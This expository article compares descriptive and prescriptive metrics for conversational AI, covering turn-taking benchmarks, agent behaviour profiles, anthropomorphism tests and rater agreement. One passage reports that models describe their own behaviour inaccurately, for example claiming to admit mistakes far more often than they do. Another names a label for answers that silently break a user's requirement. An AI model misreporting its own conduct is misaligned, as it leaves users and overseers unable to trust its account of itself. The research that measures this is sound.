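# Descriptive and prescriptive metrics for conversational AI, and how to weight them for an application

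## What it means for a metric to describe or to prescribe

A conversational AI system is a program that talks with people, in speech or writing. People who build, buy or study such systems compare them partly by behaviour metrics. Each metric measures how often, how fast or how strongly a system does one observable thing, such as stopping when someone interrupts, asking a question before it answers, or expressing sympathy. A behaviour metric is descriptive when its publisher makes no claim about which value is better. It is prescriptive when its definition includes a standard by which a higher value (or a lower one) counts as better for every user.

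Suppose a voice assistant is reading out a recipe when the user says "wait". The assistant should stop at once if the user wants to double the quantities, but not if the user is talking to a child who wants to go outside, because the user would then have to ask for the recipe again. A log entry such as "stopped 0.4 seconds after the other voice began" would be true in both cases. To count it for or against the assistant, someone has to judge what the user wanted.

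Researchers say that the person whose turn it is to speak has the floor. The floor tends to pass to someone else at a transition-relevance place, a point where the speaker could plausibly have finished. A listener who talks over the speaker to get a turn is making a floor claim, which engineers call a barge-in. A listener who murmurs "uh-huh" is producing a backchannel, a short sound that shows attention without asking for a turn. A system that keeps talking when it hears another voice is holding the floor. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts overlapping speech by the speaker's intention and gives a different response for each: stop for a floor claim, continue through a backchannel, and ignore a voice that is speaking to someone else. A detector that reacts to any voice cannot distinguish these cases. According to the survey, users complain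 most often about systems that fall silent at an "uh-huh".

Only a full-duplex system, which can listen and speak at the same time, really faces the choice. A half-duplex system does one at a time and switches on a signal. In practice, the distinction is looser. Mini-Omni2, for example, stops speaking when the user says "Stop Omni", but Lu and colleagues find that nothing else the user says while it is speaking has any effect.

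### How Full-Duplex-Bench measures turn-taking

*Full-Duplex-Bench* (Lin, Lian and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for these systems, mixes description and prescription. It plays 727 audio clips to a system, records the system's output on a synchronised track, and runs a speech recogniser over that track to get the time of every word. Most of its metrics are arithmetic on those times.

The clips test four behaviours. In the pause-handling clips, a speaker stops mid-turn and then continues; in those from real conversations, the pause lasts 0.4 to 1 second. In the backchannel clips, one person talks at length while the system can give short acknowledgements. The smooth turn-taking clips use real exchanges with gaps under 0.4 seconds, followed by five seconds of silence for the system to answer. The user-interruption clips are synthetic. GPT-4o wrote the dialogues, and a speech synthesiser read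 them in ten voices. The interrupting speech starts seven seconds after the previous utterance.

The central metric is the takeover rate, which is the fraction of clips in which the system takes over. A takeover is any speech from the system that is not a backchannel, and Lin and colleagues count an utterance as a backchannel if it lasts less than a second and has fewer than two words. "I see" therefore counts as a takeover, but a brief "mm-hmm" does not. Backchannel frequency is the number of backchannels per second of audio.

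The benchmark scores the timing of backchannels with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is 0 when they match and 1 when they do not overlap at all. The benchmark divides time into 200-millisecond windows and compares the system's distribution with that of 118 native speakers who listened to informal American English and gave brief responses where they thought it fitting. The divergence is the mean of the two distributions' distances from their average.

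Suppose there are two windows, with 90% of the human responses in the first and 10% in the second. A system that backchannels once gets a divergence of about 0.05 if it does so in the first window and about 0.76 if it does so in the second. Lin and colleagues treat a system that stays silent throughout as equally likely to respond in any window, which gives a divergence of about 0.15. In this example, silence therefore scores better than a backchannel in the wrong window. Listeners may well feel the same way, but the result follows from the convention chosen for scoring silence.

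Response latency is the time from the end of the user's speech to the start of the system's. The average includes only clips in which the system took the turn, so a system can have a low average latency while missing most of its cues to speak. For interruptions, GPT-4o also serves as a judge model (a language model that rates another system's output) and gives a score from 0 to 5 based on coherence, relevance and adaptability.

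These are the results for three of the systems that Lin and colleagues tested. Moshi is an open model that works directly on audio, Freeze-Omni is a pipeline with a separate module for deciding when to speak, and Gemini Live is a 2025 version of Google's commercial service. All three are old, but the pattern in their results is instructive.

| Behaviour tested | Metric | Printed arrow | Moshi | Freeze-Omni | Gemini Live |
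|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses, synthetic (137 clips) | Takeover rate | ↓ | 0.985 | 0.642 | 0.255 |
| Pauses, real speech (216) | Takeover rate | ↓ | 0.980 | 0.481 | 0.310 |
| Backchannels (55) | Takeover rate | ↓ | 1.000 | 0.636 | 0.091 |
| | Frequency, per second | ↑ | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.012 |
| | Divergence from human timing | ↓ | 0.957 | 0.997 | 0.896 |
| Turn-taking (119) | Takeover rate | ↑ | 0.941 | 0.336 | 0.655 |
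| | Latency, seconds | ↓ | 0.265 | 0.953 | 1.301 |
| Interruptions (200) | Takeover rate | ↑ | 1.000 | 0.867 | 0.891 |
| | Judge score, 0 to 5 | ↑ | 0.765 | 3.615 | 3.376 |
| | Latency, seconds | ↓ | 0.257 | 1.409 | 1.183 |

(One entry is odd. Lin and colleagues say they compute the divergence only where the system did not take over, and Moshi took over in every backchannel clip, so it should have no timing figure at all.)

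A column like this is a behaviour profile, which lists all of one system's behaviour metrics. Moshi's profile shows that it talks at every opportunity.

### Where the benchmark holds back from judging

Lin and colleagues report ten separate figures for each system, with no weights or overall score, so a developer who cares more about pauses than speed can give pauses more weight when reading the table. They warn that a higher backchannel frequency shows only that the system backchannels more. Whether that is better or more natural depends on timing and context. They also criticise an earlier evaluation, *Talking Turns*, for relying on a judge model trained on one set of dialogues, because its standard for good turn-taking may not apply to other kinds of conversation.

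Elsewhere in the paper, Lin and colleagues are more explicit about what a system should do. They write that it should ideally not take over while the user is speaking, and that its takeover rate after an interruption should ideally be 1. They also use arrows to mark whether higher or lower values of a metric are better.

### Four degrees of prescription

It helps to treat "descriptive" and "prescriptive" as matters of degree, because published metrics differ in how much of the judging their publishers have already done.

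The least prescriptive metric is a tally of labels with none marked as preferred. Suppose a hundred people talk over an assistant, and it stops 60 times, keeps going 30 times, and does something unclassifiable 10 times. Nobody could call that good or bad without knowing what those people wanted. Someone still has to choose the categories, but the developers of a kitchen assistant and an emergency line can draw opposite conclusions from the same tally.

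The next case is a metric reported with an arrow. The definition of takeover rate gives no direction, and the results table in *Full-Duplex-Bench* marks it with a downward arrow in three columns and an upward arrow in two. Moshi, which always talks, therefore ranks last of the three systems on pauses and first on turn-taking and interruptions, although its behaviour and the formula are the same in each case. *Full-Duplex-Bench* also warns that more frequent backchannels are not necessarily better, but its table gives backchannel frequency an upward arrow. A note under the results on the project page explains that the arrows show which values are better and that bold type marks the "best performance".

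A metric can be descriptive in its definition and prescriptive in its presentation, as most metrics in this benchmark are. The judge score is prescriptive in both, since coherence and relevance are good qualities by definition. Lin and colleagues say whether higher or lower is better in every column, but not how to weight the columns against each other, such as how many more interrupted pauses to accept for a faster answer.

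Arrows alone often don't settle which system to choose. The JSALT 2026 Conversational AI Simulator workstream's *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.0 model outputs*, an archive of reruns by a speech-research group, includes Nvidia's PersonaPlex with two different voice prompts and everything else held equal. With the first voice it took over in 23% of the synthetic pauses and answered after 0.40 seconds. With the second it took over in 64% and answered after 0.02 seconds. The arrow for pause takeovers therefore favours the first voice, while the arrow for response time favours the second. The group also fine-tuned the model with the second voice and described the result as more disciplined but less proactive. Takeovers fell from 64% to 15% in synthetic pauses and from 98% to 76% at the real ends of turns. That works as a description, but the same notes also report that the fine-tuned model beats a rival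 on eight of ten columns. Arrows make it easy to count columns this way. The count gives every column the same weight, so interruptions, which have three columns, matter more to the total than pauses, which have two.

Some publishers go further and state the correct behaviour for each scenario. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis re-scored a subset of the Full-Duplex-Bench clips. Its *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* defines pause handling as the percentage of samples in which the model "correctly does not interrupt", and backchannel handling as the percentage in which it correctly keeps talking through a "yeah" or an "mm-hmm". The calculation barely changes, since a takeover rate of 0.255 in pauses would become 74.5% correct on the same clips. The voice-AI company Sesame takes a similar approach in TurnBench, where a model has to output the times at which turns end and interruptions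 begin. The rules specify what counts as an error, such as declaring an interruption when the listener was only backchannelling.

A more prescriptive metric can be better here. An arrow on "how often the assistant stops when it hears a voice" would be wrong in one of the two kitchens, whichever way it pointed. An answer key that says *stop* when the user has a new request and *continue* when the user is talking to a child is correct in both, provided that whoever labelled the clips knew who was talking to whom. But everyone who uses the key has to agree with it. A driver might want the assistant to go quiet at any voice in the car, and the key would then mark the behaviour that driver wants as a failure.

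The most prescriptive form is a composite score, which combines several metrics into one number under a stated rule. The publisher also sets the weights, which determine how much of one behaviour is worth giving up for another. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched an index in which its Full-Duplex-Bench subset counted for one third, alongside spoken reasoning puzzles and customer-service tasks. A model could make up for a point lost on pauses and interruptions with a point gained on logic puzzles. The current index has four equal parts, and Artificial Analysis now reports the Full-Duplex-Bench subset separately. This revision cut the weight on turn-taking from one third to zero without any change in how systems handle pauses.

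Even within the turn-taking test, a single score can hide large differences in behavior. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* ranks 37 models on one conversational-dynamics score, with StepAudio 3 Realtime first at 98.9%. Moshi and Freeze-Omni are far down the list at 61.0% and 58.7%, and a reader who saw only those scores would think the two systems were similar. In the profiles above, however, Moshi talks through nearly every pause and rarely misses a turn, while Freeze-Omni misses two turns in three. The comparison is loose because the leaderboard's clips are not identical to the original ones, but the difference would still matter to a developer choosing between the two.

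### Describing, endorsing and choosing what to count

Philosophers drew this distinction long before voice assistants existed. Descriptive ethics states what people believe, while prescriptive, or normative, ethics states how they should act. For example, "people think abandoning babies is bad" is a descriptive claim, and "abandoning babies is bad" is a prescriptive one. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) uses the distinction to defend Delphi, a language model trained on 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgements.

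Critics objected that a machine that gives the most common moral answer inevitably promotes it. Jiang and colleagues reply that the World Values Survey has reported the moral views of thousands of people since 1981 without endorsing them, and that treating the popular answer as binding would take a further argument, which they do not make. Their logic is right, but the comparison is weaker on presentation, because a survey reports percentages by country, while Delphi prints "It's bad" without the words "people think". A results table makes a similar omission when it marks the better direction with an arrow but leaves out "if you want a talkative assistant". Jiang and colleagues also concede that they used prescriptive standards to evaluate the model, because they had to score its answers against something. Those standards were majority votes and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

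They also point out that the word "normative" can mislead, because social scientists use it for whatever most people in a population do. Divergence from human backchannel timing is normative in that sense, because it measures the distance from what a group of American English listeners typically did. Adding a downward arrow to show that lower is better treats typical timing as correct. That may be the right standard for a system meant to pass as an ordinary listener, but evaluators should state that they are adopting it.

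Choosing what to test also involves judgement, before there is any score to call better or worse. The original Full-Duplex-Bench has no clip in which the user turns to speak to a child, so it can describe only one of the two kitchens. Every interruption in it is meant for the system, so a system that gives way to any voice can get a perfect takeover rate, and no choice of weights would reveal the problem. *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* (Lin, Kuan and colleagues, 2025) added side conversations and background speech four months later, and *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* (Lin, Kuan and colleagues, 2026) moved on to conversations of many turns.

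## Recording behaviour without judging it

*AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang et al., 2026) compares two AI agents' responses to a parent who asks how to limit a child's tablet use automatically. (An agent here is a language model that can also take actions, such as searching the web or running code.) Claude asks about the device, while GPT gives instructions for several devices without asking. A parent who wants advice for one tablet may welcome the question, but a parent in a hurry may find it a nuisance. Neither response suits both parents, so an evaluator can reasonably report how often each system asks without judging which response is better.

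To describe behaviour well without judging it, evaluators choose behaviours on which reasonable systems differ, write a labelling rule for each one, and choose a denominator. They then collect conversations, label them, check whether the labellers agree, and publish the distribution of labels. Song and colleagues followed all these steps for 23 behaviours and 18 models.

### Choosing the behaviours

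Song and colleagues started with 2,821 categories of request from Anthropic's published data on how people use Claude, rather than with a list of traits. They kept the 1,058 that an agent could reasonably handle in several ways, grouped those into 17 domains, and wrote one task per domain. In one task, a user wants a lower energy bill but has a three-month-old baby and won't let the flat drop below 20°C. Eight models attempted each task three times, which produced 408 trajectories. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including the agent's messages, its tool calls and the user's replies.

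Three of the researchers each spent more than 20 hours reading all 408 attempts, and three language models read them too. For each task, every reader compared the 24 attempts and proposed ways they differed. This gave 716 candidate behaviours, 583 of them from the language models. Song and colleagues removed duplicates, had a language model merge the rest into 29, and then cut these to 23 by hand, dropping any that did not recur across tasks. The final list includes when the agent asks questions, how often it searches the web, and how it words a correction after criticism.

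Working from transcripts can reveal differences that nobody had thought to look for, but only among the systems in the sample. If all eight models had the same habit, no reader comparing them would have proposed it.

To test the list, Song and colleagues collected 408 new trajectories on 17 new tasks and trained a simple classifier to distinguish pairs of models using only the labels. It was right 92.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same method reached 87.2% with Act-ONOMY, a list of 46 small agent actions, and 72.8% with a psychologist's list of ten human values. Some of that lead may come from the list's greater detail, since its 23 behaviours have 116 possible labels, while the other two lists have 92 and 60 features. The test also can't show that the differences matter to anyone. One of the 23 behaviours is the use of emoji and other decorative symbols, which could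 make a model easy to recognise without affecting how useful it is.

Some of the behaviours overlap. Knowing how often an agent searches the web removes two thirds of the uncertainty about when it searches, partly because an agent that never searches is recorded as "not used" for both. For most pairs the overlap is small, with an average reduction in uncertainty of 3.4%.

### Writing the labelling rule

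Each behaviour needs a definition, a set of labels, a rule for choosing between them and a condition for "not applicable". This is a shortened version of what Song and colleagues wrote for clarifying questions:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Definition | When the agent asks for the user's input, relative to its first substantive answer |
| Labels | Before only; after only; both; not asked |
| How to decide | Look at all requests for input, in prose or through a tool, but leave out rhetorical questions and generic offers of further help |
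| Not applicable | There is too little evidence to tell |

The third row excludes closing offers such as "Would you like help with anything else?", which many assistants use. If these counted, a system that never asked for a fact would get the label "after only".

Some cases fit two labels, so the rule has to rank them. For example, an agent that is missing a fact might ask for it and also give a provisional answer based on a guess. Song and colleagues tell the labeller to find the first missing fact that could change the result and judge the agent's first response to it. A question that delays the answer ranks first, followed by a question that doesn't, and then an assumption.

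The name of a label can reintroduce judgement. For example, when a user's requirements conflict, the label "fabricates feasibility" applies to an answer that seems to meet them but breaks or changes one without saying so. "Fabricates" suggests an intention to deceive, but the agent may have missed the conflict. "Breaks a requirement without mentioning it" would cover the same answers. Rewording won't help with every behaviour. Another of the 23 is how closely the agent sticks to the request, and hardly anyone wants a "non adherent" agent.

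The measured rate of a behaviour also depends on whether "not applicable" trajectories are counted. The behaviour "self-correction framing" applies only when a user criticises an answer and the agent revises it. Suppose an agent admits a mistake in 20 trajectories, revises without admitting one in 20, and faces no criticism in 60. It admits mistakes in 20% of all trajectories but in 50% of those where the behaviour applies. Song and colleagues exclude "not applicable" trajectories in their published profiles but include them in some other analyses, including the one on fine-tuning. Both methods are legitimate, but a reader who mixed their results would see changes in behaviour that never happened. Excluding these trajectories can also make comparisons between agents uneven, because an agent that rarely needs correcting will have few cases left, and those will tend to come from the hardest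 tasks.

### Fixing the denominator

Evaluators should choose the denominator of a rate before they see any results, because the choice can change which system has the higher rate.

- A asks one question in 60 conversations and none in the other 40. It takes 200 turns in total.
- B asks four questions in each of 30 conversations and none in the other 70. It takes 600 turns in total.
- Forty of the requests leave out a fact that the answer depends on. A asks a question in 20 of those conversations, and B in all 30 of the conversations where it asks anything.

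| Metric | A | B | Which "asks more questions"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with at least one question | 60% | 30% | A |
| Questions per conversation | 0.6 | 1.2 | B |
| Questions per turn by the system | 0.30 | 0.20 | A |
| Conversations with a question, out of those missing a fact | 50% | 75% | B |

All four rows are correct. Someone who dislikes being asked any questions would look at the first row, and someone who worries about being asked too many would look at the second. A bank that needs the right account number would care most about the fourth. If the evaluator publishes the raw counts, each can calculate the figure they need.

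Even "per turn" is ambiguous. *Acoustic and Facial Markers of Perceived Conversational Success in Spontaneous Speech* (2026) notes that no definition of a turn is universally accepted, and uses one that excludes backchannels such as "mm-hmm". Counting those as turns would give the same recording more turns, and so fewer questions per turn.

Benchmarks for voice systems mix different denominators. *From Metrics to Natural Dialogue* (2026), which applies the Full-Duplex-Bench metrics to French, follows that benchmark in measuring takeovers per sample but backchannels per unit of time. Benchmarks also differ in how they average latency. Full-Duplex-Bench leaves out silent clips, while the pause test in *M3-DuplexBench* (2026) includes every sample and fills in a set value where the system never speaks. A system that usually stays silent could therefore have very different latencies under the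 two methods.

### Collecting the conversations

Real users would be the best source of conversations, but they are expensive and never behave the same way twice. Most benchmarks therefore use a language model to play the user. Song and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol and gave it private facts about each user's situation. The model reveals some of these facts only when the agent asks, so an agent that asks nothing has less information to work with. The simulated users' writing styles and ways of giving feedback follow patterns in a large collection of real chatbot conversations.

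Three outside annotators read 74 of the simulated user's messages and gave average scores of 4.55 to 4.68 out of 5 for naturalness, fit with the conversation and consistency of role. These scores are good evidence that the messages sound right, but weaker evidence that the simulated user behaves like a person over a whole conversation, since a message can sound natural even if a real user would have given up two questions earlier. Song and colleagues point out that agents act quite differently when users withhold information or grow impatient.

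The scenarios need checking as well. If a task's hidden facts contradict its opening request, an agent may ask a question only because the task makes no sense. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026) had language models score whether the parts of each test scenario fit together. As they deliberately gave more scenarios the wrong expected behaviour, the average score fell steadily. A check like this takes little effort compared with collecting thousands of conversations from faulty tasks.

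### Labelling and checking agreement

Song and colleagues had a judge model read each trajectory without seeing the agent's name, assign one label at a time and cite its evidence. They measured consistency with Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance agreement, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. AC1 was 0.851 when the same judge labelled a trajectory repeatedly and 0.718 across three different judges. Agreement between judges was higher for the list of agent actions, such as searching the web, than for the list of human values, such as tradition (0.755 versus 0.383).

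AC1 has the form

AC1 = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the labellers agree and *p*ₑ is an estimate of how often they would agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, an older statistic, has the same form but estimates chance differently. The difference matters for rare behaviours. Suppose two judges read 100 conversations and each finds a rare behaviour in three of them, but never in the same three. They agree on the other 94. Kappa puts chance agreement at 0.942 and comes out at −0.03. AC1 puts it at 0.058 and comes out at 0.94. Song and colleagues chose AC1 because kappa can be low even when a judge hardly ever disagrees with itself, which is a fair reason. But in this example the judges have a near-perfect AC1 and have not agreed on a single instance of the behaviour. For rare labels, it helps to publish how often labellers agree that the behaviour occurred.

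Judges can also agree and still be wrong, so three human annotators labelled 17 of the trajectories on all 23 behaviours. Of these 391 decisions, the annotators were unanimous on 47%, split two to one on 46%, and gave three different labels on 7%. Qwen3.8-27B, the judge Song and colleagues chose, matched the human majority 83.5% of the time. That figure leaves out the 27 decisions with no majority, which were presumably the hardest. Across all 391, the judge matched individual annotators 65% to 82% of the time. The annotators matched one another 63% of the time, so much of the disagreement probably comes from the rules rather than the judge.

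The 17 trajectories also provide at most 17 human decisions for checking the judge on any one behaviour. The judge could do badly on one behaviour without this showing in the overall figure.

The published profiles also rely on a single judge, which comes from the same family as three of the 18 models. Hiding the models' names may not prevent bias if the judge labels a familiar style differently. Descriptive labels don't remove this risk, because a judge can mislabel behaviour without favouring any of it. Using judges from several developers would help reveal the problem.

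### Publishing the profile, and seeing whether it lasts

For the benchmark, 18 models attempted 86 new tasks three times each, producing 4,644 trajectories. Each model's profile is the distribution of labels on all 23 behaviours. When information is missing, the larger GPT and Claude models tend to state their assumptions, while Qwen's and Google's models more often fill the gap without mentioning it. Qwen models and Claude Opus 5 search the web more than GPT and Gemma models do.

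The full distribution is worth publishing because models that behave very differently can have the same most common label. For example, "asks no questions" is the most common label both for a model that asks none in 51% of tasks and for one that asks none in 95%.

Song and colleagues compare profiles using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. If one model asks a question in 70% of tasks and another in 40%, and "asks" and "doesn't ask" are the only labels, the distance is 0.3. The similarity of two profiles is one minus their average distance over all 23 behaviours. Similarity averages 0.80 across pairs of models. It is much higher within the GPT-5.6 family, at 0.93, but only 0.77 among the three Claude models, so a developer can't assume that a smaller Claude model will behave like a larger one.

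A profile is useful only if it holds on tasks outside the benchmark. Song and colleagues repeatedly split the tasks into two groups, built a profile for each model from each group, and checked whether a model's nearest match in the other group was itself. It was 42% of the time with one task in the first group, 80% with nine, and 90% with half of the 86 tasks. With half the tasks, the nearest match was always at least from the same model family. These results are encouraging, but they don't establish whether a given gap between two systems exceeds sampling error. All the tasks shared one simulated user model, one system prompt and one set of tools, so the profiles may be less stable when any of those change.

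Models often describe their own behaviour inaccurately, although asking them would be much easier than recording what they do. Song and colleagues asked 14 models about 23 behaviours. A model's most frequent answer matched what it most often did for only 51% of the behaviours, against 33% for random answers. In 91% of their answers, the models said they asked questions both before and after their first answer to a user, but they did so in 16% of cases. In 96% of answers, they said they admitted mistakes explicitly, but they did so in 23% of cases. A model's self-report also described the other models almost as well as it described the model itself.

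Instructions can change a profile, but unevenly. Song and colleagues told two Gemma models to adopt their own rarest label on each behaviour in turn. The label's average frequency rose from 3.6% to 23.0% in the larger model and from 3.3% to 21.5% in the smaller one. In the larger model, heavy use of decorative symbols rose from 17% to 98%, and asking questions both before and after the first answer rose from 6% to 53%, but citing sources throughout the answer only rose from 4% to 7%. The averages probably understate what ordinary instructions can do, because many of the rarest labels are rare for good reason. For example, one instruction was to drop a user's requirement and restore it only after a reminder. A developer who wants a model to ask more questions can at least try instructing it to do so before switching models.

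Fine-tuning had less effect. Song and colleagues trained the smaller Gemma model on transcripts from Claude Opus 5, whose profile was the furthest from its own. Gemma's similarity to Opus was 0.604 before training, 0.601 after it was trained to imitate the transcripts, and 0.607 after it was trained to prefer them to its own. The training was light, with 258 transcripts and 27 model updates in the imitation run, so heavier training might well have more effect.

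### Behaviour that takes several turns to appear

*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar procedure to 14 behaviours that may lead people to see a chatbot as human. These include saying "I", claiming a childhood or a body, expressing desires, and showing empathy. Its benchmark, AnthroBench, tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large. All four are long out of date, so the results are more useful as evidence about the method than about current chatbots.

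Ibrahim and colleagues wrote 120 opening messages, such as "What was your favourite thing to do as a child?", and had a language model adapt each one to eight situations, two each for friendship, life coaching, career development and general planning. This gave 960 five-turn conversations per model, with another language model playing the user. A program counted first-person pronouns. For the other 13 behaviours, three judge models from different developers each labelled every reply three times. Each judge's most common answer became its vote, and a behaviour counted as present if at least two judges voted for it.

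The four models had similar profiles. First-person pronouns and validation (affirming the user's feelings or opinions) each appeared in more than half of every model's messages. The opening messages invite human-like replies, so these figures don't show how common the behaviours are in everyday use.

For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came in the second turn or later, so a single-turn test would have missed them. This result alone doesn't show that chatbots become more human-like as a conversation goes on. If a behaviour had a constant 10% chance of appearing in each turn, 76% of the five-turn conversations containing it would still first show it after the first turn. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that human-like behaviour in one reply made it more likely in the next. That is better evidence of a build-up, although some topics may prompt such behaviour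 throughout a conversation.

When Ibrahim and colleagues used other models to simulate the user, or made the simulated user needy or sceptical, the frequencies of individual behaviours changed. The order of the broad categories stayed the same, with relationship-building first each time. That order is safer to rely on than the exact percentages.

Some labels were also much more reliable than others. Human raters agreed 87% of the time on whether a reply claimed a personal history, but only 56% of the time on whether it showed empathy. Ibrahim and colleagues report that the judge models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. For empathy, that level of agreement is low, so a small difference between two systems' empathy rates would mean very little. The raters agreed 96% of the time on explicit claims of friendship or romance with the user. But Krippendorff's alpha,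 another statistic that corrects for chance, was only 0.10, because such claims were so rare that raters could agree on nearly every message by answering no.

As a group, these behaviours affect how human a chatbot seems. Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,101 people talk for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro. They instructed one version to show the human-like behaviours and the other to avoid them. On a five-point scale of human-likeness, the first scored 4.00 and the second 3.25. People who had talked to the first version also used more human language when they described it afterwards. The study doesn't show which behaviours matter, because all of them changed at once, or whether seeming human is good. The two versions also differed from each other much more than the four ordinary models did.

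### Averages that hide the setting

Ibrahim and colleagues found the most human-like behaviour in conversations about friendship, followed by life coaching, the other emotional setting. An average over all four settings would therefore mislead a company building a travel planner.

An average can even reverse a comparison. Burdisso, Baroudi and colleagues (2025), in *SDialog*, tested whether customer-service agents ask callers to verify their identity. Callers who wanted to change an address had to verify it, but callers who only asked about service plans did not. These are the results for the smallest and largest of the four models, with two averages calculated from them:

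| Agent asks for verification | Smallest model (0.6B) | Largest model (14B) |
|---|---|---|
| When the caller needs to verify | 82% | 100% |
| When the caller does not | 63% | 6% |
| Average, if half of callers need to | 73% | 53% |
| Average, if nine in ten need to | 80% | 91% |

The small model asks most callers whether or not there is a reason to, while the large model asks almost exactly those who need to be asked. The first average nevertheless makes the small model look more careful. The second average puts the large model ahead, but only because the mix of callers has changed. Reporting the two settings separately avoids the problem.

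Voice systems show the same effect. For *TURNBENCH*, Jiang, Sanabria and colleagues (2026) recorded 154 conversations of six types and tested how well systems detect interruptions. One of OpenAI's detectors, which relies on sound alone, wrongly reported an interruption for 38% of the backchannels and stray noises in arguments and 54% of those in casual chat. Every system they tested on interruptions did worse in casual chat than in arguments. Casual chat also has more backchannels, about 5.2 a minute against 3.1 in arguments, so the gap in errors per minute would be even wider than the percentages suggest.

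### The same name for different events

Even a careful profile can mislead readers who compare it with one from another benchmark. Jiang and colleagues complain that each full-duplex benchmark defines backchannels and interruptions in its own way, so an apparent improvement may come only from a change of definition. Lu and colleagues point out that Full-Duplex-Bench and FD-Bench, despite their similar names, are independent series.

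The definitions of a backchannel support the complaint. Suppose a listener says "I see" in 0.6 seconds, or "oh wow, that's amazing" in 1.4 seconds, and doesn't want to take a turn in either case.

| Benchmark | What counts as a backchannel | "I see" | "Oh wow, that's amazing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Duplex-Bench | Under 1 second and fewer than two words | No | No |
| *M3-DuplexBench* | Under 1 second and fewer than four pieces of transcript | Yes | No |
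| TurnBench | Any listener sound that doesn't claim the floor, however long | Yes | Yes |

A system that said "I see" in every pause would have a takeover rate of 100% under the first definition and 0% under the second.

Interruption metrics have similar problems. In FLEXI (2025), interruption latency is the time the system takes to stop talking, while in Full-Duplex-Bench it is the time the system takes to reply. For backchannel timing, FLEXI compares systems with positions chosen by GPT-4o, whereas Full-Duplex-Bench uses human listeners. FLEXI also allows a system to fall silent at a user's "uh-huh" if the system resumes its original sentence within a second. Under a rule that requires the system to keep talking, the same pause could count as a failure.

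Jiang and colleagues base their definitions of backchannels and interruptions on research into human conversation, which brings them closer to what people mean by those terms. However, someone has to judge whether a listener wanted the floor, whereas a program can apply a limit on seconds and words to any recording. Three annotators labelled each conversation, and their agreement was good, with a chance-corrected score of 0.78. They disagreed mostly over whether an overlapping sound was a turn, an interruption or a backchannel. The scoring ignores stretches without a majority label, which excludes some of the most ambiguous moments. It keeps 84% of the annotators' labels in casual conversations and 89% in instructional ones. Jiang and colleagues also publish each annotator's labels, so other researchers can study the disagreements or apply a different rule.

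## Deciding which behaviours need a fixed standard

An evaluator can describe some behaviours and set a standard for others in the same benchmark. Users disagree about clarifying questions, so it is enough to report how often an assistant asks them, without saying whether more or fewer is better. But nobody with a nut allergy wants almonds in their biscuits, so an evaluator who reports that an assistant "adds almonds in 4% of recipes" for these users should also say that a lower rate is better.

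Many behaviours are harder to place. This table compares three of them on five points that affect the choice.

| | Asking a question before answering | Replying quickly | Responding to signs of suicide risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one standard suit every use? | No, because users want different things | Only if it varies with what the speaker wants | Nearly always |
| Can studies compare results? | Yes, if they publish raw counts | Yes for seconds; for a standard, only with the same reference speakers | Only with the same rubric and judge |
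| What does labelling cost? | Little, since a judge model can spot a question | Almost nothing for seconds; several people per clip to label intentions | A lot at first, since clinicians have to write and check the rubric |
| Whose norm might a standard impose? | That of people who like questions, or of people who don't | That of the speakers in the recordings | That of the clinicians who wrote it |
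| How easily can developers optimise for the test? | Easily, once a question earns a point | Very easily, by answering everything at once | Less easily, if false alarms also count against the system |

A fixed standard works best for suicide risk, while questions are better served by a plain description. Reply speed is harder to classify because a time in seconds doesn't show whether a fast reply was welcome.

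### Using human timing as the standard

Human conversations are an obvious source for a timing standard. *Neither Silence nor Overlap Is Failure* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) uses them to build TACT, a benchmark that scores when a system starts to speak. Suppose someone says "So what would I even do with a boat?" and then falls silent for 1.5 seconds. The listener is already late if the speaker wants an answer, but should stay quiet if the speaker is thinking aloud. A benchmark that applies the same time window to every reply will misjudge one of these cases.

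Shamsaie and Modarressi collected 9,728 episodes, about 73 hours, mostly from five public collections of recorded conversation. Each episode ends at a point where the listener might speak. For each episode, three to five annotators each chose one of six labels for what the speaker was doing. A judge model's output counts for 30% of the final label. Where the annotators disagreed, the label records the disagreement as a set of probabilities.

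| What the speaker is doing | Share of episodes | How acceptable silence is (0 to 1) | Roughly when listeners start, if they speak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants an answer now | 31.6% | 0.05 | 0.4 s after the turn ends |
| Pausing but keeping the floor | 18.2% | 0.90 | 3.0 s after |
| Wants a considered answer | 16.1% | 0.40 | 1.9 s after |
| Inviting the listener to chime in | 15.3% | 0.45 | 0.2 s *before* the turn ends |
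| Abandoning the sentence | 9.6% | 0.50 | 2.7 s after |
| Asking a rhetorical question | 9.2% | 0.85 | 2.6 s after |

The standard combines human behaviour with human opinion, because its timing column comes from what listeners did and its silence column comes from annotators' ratings of whether silence would be acceptable.

For a given intent, the timing score is

score = 1 − ∫ *w*(*t*) [*H*(*t*) − *S*(*t*)]² d*t* / ∫ *w*(*t*) d*t*

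where *t* runs from two seconds before the end of the turn to five seconds after it. *H*(*t*) is the share of people who would have started to respond by time *t*. *S*(*t*) is 0 until the system speaks and 1 from then on. The weight *w*(*t*) is largest at the moments when people are most likely to start.

Suppose the speaker pauses but intends to continue. Nine people in ten would say nothing, so *H*(*t*) never rises above 0.1. If the system also says nothing, the squared gap stays at or below 0.01, and the score is at least 0.99. If it starts talking after 0.3 seconds, the squared gap is at least 0.81 from then on, and the score is about 0.2 at most. The same fast reply would score well if the speaker wanted an answer.

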